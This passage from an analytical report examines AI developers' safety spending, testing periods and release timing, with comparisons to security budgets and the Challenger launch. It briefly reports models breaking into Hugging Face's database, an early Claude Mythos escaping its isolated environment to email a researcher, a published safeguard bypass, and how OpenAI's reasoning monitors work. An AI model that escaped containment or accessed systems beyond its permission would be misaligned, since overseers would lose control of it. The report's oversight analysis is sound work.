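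Very few of the security chiefs calculated a return on investment. One did not want to tell the board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years, because he thought this would not persuade executives. Another called return on investment a fallacy in security, which he regarded as a cost of doing business. A security chief at a retailer did make the calculation for stolen credit-card records, since he could estimate the fine (about $2 million) and the cost of cleaning up, but he thought the calculation made no sense for encryption. These practices are far from Gordon and Loeb's model, which calculates an exact optimum.

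When the researchers asked the executives what they used to set priorities, they most often chose industry best practices and formal frameworks (published lists of protections or procedures for assessing risk). Past attacks on their own company came third and quantitative measures fourth. "What peers are doing" seems to have come last. But industry best practices largely describe what peers do, so an executive who follows them may be imitating other companies without thinking of it that way.

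Frameworks also helped security chiefs get funding, because they could show the board a plan instead of a list of products. Frameworks may have made the chiefs more confident too. All ten companies whose security chiefs answered the relevant questions and thought they were spending appropriately used a framework, compared with two-thirds of the 12 that thought they were spending too little. This doesn't show that the money was well spent. The companies in the study generally paid more attention to process than to outcomes, according to ENR's *Survey Tells How Firms Manage Investing in Cybersecurity*.

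The size of the budget seemed to depend more on breaches. Outside government, 88% of the executives said their budgets had grown, and most of those interviewed attributed their managers' support to recent attacks in the news, especially one on the health insurer Anthem, though many of their companies had not been attacked. Five executives felt they lacked support. Their companies had had no recent security problems and saw no need to do more than the law required. Boards appear to think similarly. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how boards oversee security, found that directors without expertise often ask whether an attack they have read about could happen to their company, and that some rely on the security chief to teach them how to supervise security.

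Judgments about the right level of spending also seemed self-serving. In Moore and colleagues' study, 46% of executives thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, but only 7% thought the same of their peers.

The study was small and exploratory. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it and recruited most of the participants, and the interviews took place when breaches were getting unusual attention. Several executives had more trouble hiring people than getting money. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,083 managers in Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States, which found that limited resources were still an obstacle, as were talent shortages and resistance within companies.

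### Challenger and the drift of acceptable risk

Unlike a budget, which a firm can correct the following year, a launch cannot be undone. The best-known study of a launch decision is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

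The design did not allow for any damage to these rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They concluded from tests that the ring would have sealed even with deeper damage, and accepted the risk. When they found more erosion after later flights, they compared it with the damage a ring could survive in tests instead of with the original design. In January 1985, gas got past the first ring. The engineers relied on the second ring as a backup, and flights continued.

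Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Each time the engineers noticed a warning sign, they analysed it and formally classed it as acceptable, and the next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, and that the organisation's idea of a normal flight had changed. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule.

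The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the risk was low. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, a thousand times the managers' figure, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%. Feynman also objected to the claim that an O-ring eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three, since it was not meant to erode at all.

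On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The engineers had struggled to show that cold damaged the rings, partly because they concentrated on flights with damage, some of which were in warm weather. When the commission later compared all the flights, it found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below and on three of the 20 warmer ones.

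The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it emphasizes culture at the expense of power. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that managers at NASA and Thiokol had simply overruled engineers who thought the launch was unsafe. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the joint could be catastrophic, so the risk had clearly not become normal to him. Vaughan did not deny the pressure to launch, but thought it had become so routine at NASA that managers no longer saw themselves as trading safety for speed.

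Perrow's explanation seems stronger for the last evening, and Vaughan's for the preceding four years, when the engineers themselves repeatedly accepted the damage. Vaughan explains how a limit can drift, but organisations often relax a standard because experience has shown it to be too strict. Because she studied a launch that ended in disaster, her study cannot establish how often such drift is dangerous.

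### What carries over to AI developers

The studies of hurdle rates and borrowing report averages over thousands of companies, but only a handful develop frontier models. Any one of these could differ greatly from the average, for example because its chief executive has strong views. The finding that followers copy leaders is also hard to apply when several companies are close to the lead and their order keeps changing.

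A company that grows rapidly can learn less from its own past. Shuttle engineers could compare the same joint from one flight to the next. An AI developer has even less evidence to use, because its good safety record comes from earlier, less capable models. If its compute is growing rapidly, a developer that devotes a constant share of it to safety would spend far more on safety every year, but would not necessarily keep up with the risk.

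AI developers also have less evidence for choosing best practices. Security frameworks are based on a long record of actual attacks, and an industry that copies a bad framework has a chance of discovering the mistake. No such record exists for the most severe harms from AI. If developers adopt one another's tests and thresholds, their agreement may give them the same confidence that frameworks gave the executives in Moore and colleagues' study, but with much less experience to justify it.

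The greatest difference may be who gets hurt. A company that suffers a breach pays for much of the damage, and NASA lost its own crew and spacecraft. When an AI developer's failures harm outsiders, the developer can meet all its internal targets while the damage grows. In Cyert and March's theory, it would then have no reason to look for a better policy. Publicity could partly make up for this, as it did when other companies raised their security budgets after the attack on Anthem. But outsiders may never hear about failures during testing or internal deployment unless the developer discloses them.

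Perrow's objection also applies to AI. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring during tests had not come to see the risk as normal, but they lacked the authority to change the release date.

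## What developers have pledged and what they can be shown to spend

Nobody has accounts of safety spending at AI developers comparable to the decades of company accounts that economists can use to study borrowing or hurdle rates. The evidence comes instead from public promises, former employees, job titles, lists of publications and a few disclosures about compute.

### Two proposed shares

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems that might be smarter than all humans combined. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike.

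A year later, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for a larger commitment from the whole field. Gan notes that in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, an article in *Science*, they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Neither number seems to come from a calculation of costs and benefits. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes the 20% as a signal of how serious OpenAI was. Gan's model of a laboratory's compute gives a rough idea of how ambitious a third would be. In the main case, capability research keeps 50% of all compute and the best constant share for safety is 14.8%, so safety gets about 23% of the compute used for research. A third would require 25% of all compute. But if the regulator lets customers lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, it would choose a fixed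 safety share of about 30% of all compute. Whether a third of research compute is too much or too little therefore depends on how much service one is willing to give up, as well as on Gan's guesses about the danger.

### How much OpenAI had promised

A person familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that the company never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The pledge's wording could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

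The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year. If its compute had tripled every year from 2023, the promised amount would have become a small part of the total:

| Reading of the promise | Share of that year's compute: year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
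|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% a year for three years, then the remaining 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even under the strictest reading of its promise, OpenAI could have kept it while spending less than 1% of its compute on the problem in the final year. Under the loosest reading, nobody could have shown before the fourth year that the company was breaking it.

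### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, although it was using far less than the promised amount.

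The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%, far below 20% or even 5% a year. That share could still fit a plan to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

Leike resigned shortly before OpenAI broke up the team. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint about the company's priorities. Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

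OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in reply to Leike that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theories about making future models safe. This might be a good reason to spend the compute differently, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI was spending.

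Altman later defended changing course in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him from the New Yorker profile as saying that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, while things in his field "change extremely quickly". If they do, there is little reason to rely on a company's four-year promise about compute, even when it is new.

Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team got so little compute. Five said its problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought that without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share. If these last sources are right, bargaining among executives determined spending, and the published number had little effect. None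 of the four explanations (fixed yardsticks, peer practice, cost-of-capital reasoning and incident response) describes this well.

All of these people spoke anonymously, and some were afraid of losing their equity in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never enforced this clause and was removing it. Former employees are nearly the only source on a developer's internal budgets, so such agreements can hide a broken promise for a long time.

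Rivals may also affect who gets compute. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to executives for computing "credits", and those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute, but he gave no figure for safety.

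### Counting people

Outsiders can learn employees' job titles more easily than they can learn how a company uses its chips. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. It found 373, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so these 373 people made up at most 3.4% of staff.

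The search could have overcounted or undercounted safety staff. Glass.ai included temporary safety fellows and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), some of whom may not be employees. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", but it probably missed others whose public profiles do not mention safety. If it found only half of the safety staff, the real share would be nearly 7%.

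According to the version of the column in Mint, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. None of the three gave its own figure, before or after seeing the estimate. xAI did not reply.

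Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Searching for job titles counts an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards as either one safety employee or none, when the accurate figure is 40% of one. But only Anthropic has the records needed for a more accurate count, and it declined to use them.

Headcount is also a poor measure of what a team achieves. Olson notes that a core team of about a dozen did most of the work on protein folding that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. A few safety researchers with plenty of compute might accomplish more than a large team whose requests for chips are refused. The Superalignment team's headcount would have been 25 whether or not OpenAI had kept its promise.

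### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) measured what companies publish, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

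Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke because the company has the strongest reputation for safety. But the 90% confidence intervals of the three companies overlap or nearly overlap. OpenAI had 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can change its share for an average year by about 17 percentage points.

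The sources also differ, since a company blog post is a kind of announcement, while an index of papers includes routine work. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it publishes many safety articles. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science research that has little to do with frontier language models, which lowers its safety share.

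Secrecy is a more basic problem, because developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects. Half of its publications are then about safety, although safety is a tenth of its research. If it keeps another five capability projects secret, safety's share of its publications rises to two-thirds. Publication counts can therefore make a company look more devoted to safety when it has only become more secretive. Anthropic's decline, in turn, may simply reflect that the company has begun to write more about its products.

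### Following the compute

The research group Epoch AI has tried to find out what developers do with their compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated how much computation went into the final training of each released model, then converted this into dollars using assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent.

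| Developer | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore spent about $4.5 billion on compute for other research and development, such as trying out ideas, generating training data and training models it never released. That sum presumably includes its safety experiments, but Denain and Wu don't list them separately, so the table doesn't show whether safety took 1% of the money or 20%.

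Gan calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to everything else, including research, model development, the company's own use of its models and free users. Much of Anthropic's compute evidently does not earn revenue directly, but the accounts do not show how much of it goes to safety.

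Anthropic's measurement from July 2026 is the most direct evidence. Besides the 6% of research compute that went to safety in the sample week, the company reported a share of 12% for research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni. The measurement covers only one week, and Gan notes that it relies on "best-effort" labels for what each job was for. A week in which a large training run started or ended could have given a different result. Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

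Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate. If research took 60% of this, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and safety took 6% of research compute all quarter, as it did in the July week, safety research used about $360 million of compute in those three months. As Anthropic classifies the work, the total would have been at most about $600 million, even if the company had used all of its compute for research.

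Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, by You's estimate. It may now spend about that much on safety compute every quarter. This is encouraging if safety research needs a certain amount of compute to succeed, but if the danger grows along with the compute, the 6% matters more.

### OpenAI's monitoring bill

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's database, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system. One part reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and others monitor the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, the run stops.

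The extra 20% of compute applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. At first, the system covered training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models used tools, as well as all inference with Astra, a model then unreleased. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitored inference used. If that share were 10 of every 100 units, monitoring would add two units, compared with ten if it were 50.

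The covered part has probably grown since then. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings. Unless the system became cheaper to run, its total cost would have risen several times over, while the published 20% figure stayed the same.

In an August interview that thezvi quotes, Altman also said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he did not say how much. The increase looks more like a response to the break-in than the result of a fixed rule for spending, since it came afterward and OpenAI announced no target share.

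Limiting a risky model does not by itself move compute to safety. In August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, and in the following week the chips allocated to models of its class fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the drop for Astra-class models alone would greatly overstate how much OpenAI had slowed down. The Next Web does not report how much of the compute that moved to other models went to safety research and how much went to capability research.

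### Why the percentages cannot be compared

OpenAI's promise and its monitoring bill are both "20%", but they have almost nothing else in common. Most of the other figures also divide one kind of effort by a different kind of total:

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Research on controlling superhuman AI | OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, used over four years | A promise |
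| At least a third | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets | A proposal |
| 3.4% | People with signs of safety work in public sources | All staff at four companies | Glass.ai's estimate |
| 6% | Safety research | Anthropic's research compute in one week | The company's own labels |
| About 20% | Monitoring | The OpenAI inference that it monitors | The company's own estimate |

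A hypothetical developer uses 60 units of compute for research, including 3.6 for safety, and 40 to serve customers. It also monitors half of its customers' use, which adds 20% to the compute for that half, or four units. The developer could truthfully report that safety takes 6% of its research compute, that safety research and monitoring together take about 7% of all its compute, or that monitoring adds 20% to the compute for the use it covers. If two identical developers each published only one of these figures, the one reporting 20% would seem to do about three times as much as the one reporting 6%.

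People who repeat these figures also tend to omit what the percentages are shares of. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Anthropic's July measurement showed 6 to 12% of its computing resources going to "safety monitoring". The percentages were shares of research compute, and they covered safety work in general.

Converting chips, salaries and delay to money would help only partly, because $100 million spent on researchers buys something different from $100 million spent on monitoring. Lost time is probably the largest cost of holding back a finished model, and it would also be hard to price.

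### What counts as safety work

Even with the same denominator, two developers could report different safety shares because they classify the work differently. The choice of rule can affect the result more than a large change in the research itself. Suppose that, of every 100 units of research compute, 6 go to work that mainly improves safety, 14 to work that helps safety and capability equally, and 80 to capability alone. Under Anthropic's rule of counting equal contributions as capability work, safety's share is 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would make it 13%, and counting all of it as safety would make it 20%.

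This problem is likely to grow as developers build safety into ordinary training. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had "moved safety work deeper into the model lifecycle" and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour. A separate experiment on deception has its own budget, but when a single training run teaches a model both to write code and to follow its users' limits, no part of the electricity bill can be counted as spending on safety alone. A developer that improved its practice in this way might even report a lower safety share, because work it once ran as separate projects would now be part of every training run.

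Dean and Larsen propose that companies record the purpose of each job when it runs. A company would log every job's chip hours, user, model and data, and sort the jobs into categories such as research, monitoring and inference for customers. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. That may be accurate enough to confirm that a company has cut its capability research by half. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than Anthropic's whole safety effort, so auditors could not tell whether that effort had doubled or disappeared.

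### No regular safety budget

None of these developers appears to publish a regular safety budget. Gan points out that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as a single pool that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company may therefore not keep a safety budget even internally. Public promises have also become less specific about money since 2023. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. According to Gan, the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

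Anthropic's measurement comes closest to a budget line. The company plans to publish its measurements regularly and wants to let outside evaluators work inside the company and follow the figures. It has suggested that other developers publish comparable numbers, though there is no standard method for producing them. Repeated measurements using the same labels could show whether the share holds steady as the company's compute grows, or rises only after something goes wrong.

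## How long developers test models and when they release them

Developers mostly keep their safety budgets private, but their release dates are public, and so is some information about how long they test their models. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. It seems to have spent much less time testing its later models.

### From six months to a few days

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

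In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's newest models now had only days to do so. One of them called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster, and defended its practice of testing "near final" models.

Automation could make up for some of the lost time. In the release formula, the remaining risk depends on the speed of testing multiplied by its length, so five days can replace six months if testing becomes about 36 times as fast. A program that sends a model thousands of dangerous requests can probably run that much faster with more chips. Experiments with people can't be sped up that much, because the participants need time to do their tasks. One example is a human uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well volunteers do a dangerous task with and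 without a model's help.

Developers have released recent models without these slower tests. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that none of nine leading companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7.

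Skipping the trial may be reasonable when a new model is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic argued similarly about a different danger when it said the step from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was too small to meaningfully raise the risk from misaligned behaviour. But after several small steps without a trial, the model on sale is much stronger than the last one tested. The risk that NASA accepted grew gradually in a similar way before the Challenger launch.

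### What outside testers get

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute combined system cards with companies' answers to a survey. It asked for the longest continuous period that any outside evaluator had access to a model before release.

| Model | Outside evaluators | Longest access | Outside tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated |
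| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and US and UK government institutes | Two to three weeks | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular | Not stated | Yes |

The six months for GPT-4 cover OpenAI's whole testing effort, while the figures in the table cover one evaluator's access and leave out the company's own tests. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that testing has shrunk from six months to three weeks. The table's figures are also maximums, so other evaluators of the same model may have had only a few days.

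What evaluators can test in that time also depends on the access they have. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of GPT-5.5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind turned off the relevant safety filters. Both companies limited how many requests evaluators could send. If the limit were 10,000 a day, an evaluator could send 140,000 requests in two weeks, and doubling either the limit or the time would raise that to 280,000.

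Evaluators may also test a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations. OpenAI gave evaluators both early versions of GPT-5.5 and candidates for the final release.

OpenAI's outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 only after employees across the company had begun to use it. Their findings could still influence the public release, but not the decision to deploy the model internally. Some testing continues after release. From 23 April to 22 June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on each of five biology questions. This search lasted about three times as long as any outside evaluator's access before the release.

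### How much companies publish

A panel of seven experts graded the companies in the index. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta scored 1.32 and the other five companies scored less than 1. On risk assessment, the category that covers testing, the top three each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

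Imitation does not seem to have produced a common standard across the industry, although the identical grades at the top might suggest that the leading companies copy one another's tests. Several companies still neither publish system cards nor hire outside evaluators, even though they can easily see that their rivals do both.

The grades partly reflect how much each company discloses. The panel relied on public documents and on survey answers from five of the nine companies, and the Future of Life Institute could not verify the answers. xAI did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, although the panel also criticised gaps in its tests. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations.

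Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Reuters reported in October 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

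The method makes the share look low. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted 116 research models as well as 741 products, and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

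SemiAnalysis also did not count American releases in the same way, so its figures cannot show how large the difference between the two countries is. The figures don't show how much Chinese companies test in private, either. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. But rivals cannot copy tests they never see, and customers cannot consider unpublished results when choosing a model.

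### Whether release dates follow rivals

Developers have released several important models at almost the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour (IBM, *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*). The two companies again released models within hours of each other in September (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) noted that the September releases came while people were supposedly slowing frontier development. In November, OpenAI and Google updated their models in the same week (FORSMILE, *今週のAIニュース9選*, 2026).

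Developers also released many models the previous November. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, so it does not cover new flagship models that four companies released before it was published in December. The table adds other releases, with dates from Epoch AI, from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which studies how share prices react to new models, and from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models what developers achieve by holding releases back.

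| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Epoch AI |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Epoch AI |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* |
| After 8 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 (xAI), Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Future of Life Institute |
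| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, within an hour | IBM |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Epoch AI |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | *Who Does Withholding Delay?* |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, within hours | Gulf News |
| Week of 16 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon | FORSMILE |

Some of these coincidences would happen even if every company ignored the others. If the leading developers together released about 26 major models a year, or one every two weeks on average, and the dates were random, about ten releases would be followed by another within a week, and about two by another within a day. Two same-day launches in one year would not be surprising at that rate.

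Two launches within an hour would be much rarer, about once in 13 years, if companies released models at any time of day or night. But if they all launched on weekdays in the same four-hour period, when American journalists and customers are at work, chance alone would produce such a pair about every 19 months.

Shared conditions also bring releases closer together. If two developers receive the same new chips in January, train for four months and test for six weeks, both will be ready in mid-June, even if they know nothing about each other. Conferences have a similar effect. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on the first day of its annual developer conference, a date it had announced months before.

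A company also cannot build or properly test a model in the hour after a rival's launch. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.3-Codex ready, so it could have changed only the announcement time in response. It might have cut testing short earlier if it had heard that Anthropic was about to launch, but the release dates are not evidence that it did.

Companies can change other parts of a launch quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was about a week old. It also cut Astra's price per token (the unit of text that models process) by 20% from the previous version, which FORSMILE noted exactly matched Fable 5.2's price. This looks like a response to a rival, although OpenAI may have chosen the price for other reasons.

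No published study appears to have tested whether frontier developers time their releases to match their rivals'. *Racing to Release* (2026) is the closest, but it covers modified versions of open models on Hugging Face. Modified models tended to receive fewer "likes" the longer their developers waited after the original model came out. This gives those developers a reason to release quickly, but frontier developers with paying customers have different incentives, and the study did not examine whether one developer's launch makes another launch sooner.

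A better test would follow Leary and Roberts' approach to studying company borrowing. Researchers would look for an event that directly delayed only one developer, such as a fire at its data centre, and see whether its rivals then took longer to release their models. There are so few frontier developers that researchers might have to wait years for enough of these events. For now, accounts of what people inside a company decided are better evidence than dates. Altman's "code red" after Google released a stronger model shows that a rival's launch can change OpenAI's priorities, but not that OpenAI shortened any safety test.

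### Releasing a model to some people first

A developer that is unsure about a model can also release smaller versions first, or release it only to certain people. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it was worried that people would use the model to produce misleading text on a large scale. In February it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Each of the earlier releases gave OpenAI and outside researchers a few months to see what people did with a weaker model.

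On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. During tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and an early version had escaped from its isolated environment and emailed the researcher in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 cybersecurity partners so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

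*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the choice between releasing a model publicly and giving it to defenders first as a game between a defender and an attacker. Both get the new model in a public release, but the attacker has only the previous one while defenders have early access. The benefit of early access depends on the difference between the two models, not on how powerful the new one is. If the old model can find 900 of a program's flaws and the new one can find 1,000, the head start helps the defender with only 100 of them. If the old model can find only 100, the head start helps with 900. The paper applies the game to a series of releases that ends with the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

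A head start is also worth less if attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months. After DeepSeek published R1, a capable reasoning model, in January 2025, no American developer's release policy could restrict access to it.

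Open-weight developers can also release in stages, but they can't undo the last stage, publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. During those 11 days it could have withdrawn the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when access through the developer's service starts, when its weights are published, and when a given group of users can run it. A single "release date" can be misleading because a small company may still be unable to run a very large model long after it can download it.

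### When governments affect the date

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The next day, someone published a technique that allegedly got around these safeguards. Anthropic examined the technique and said it revealed only minor, previously known flaws.

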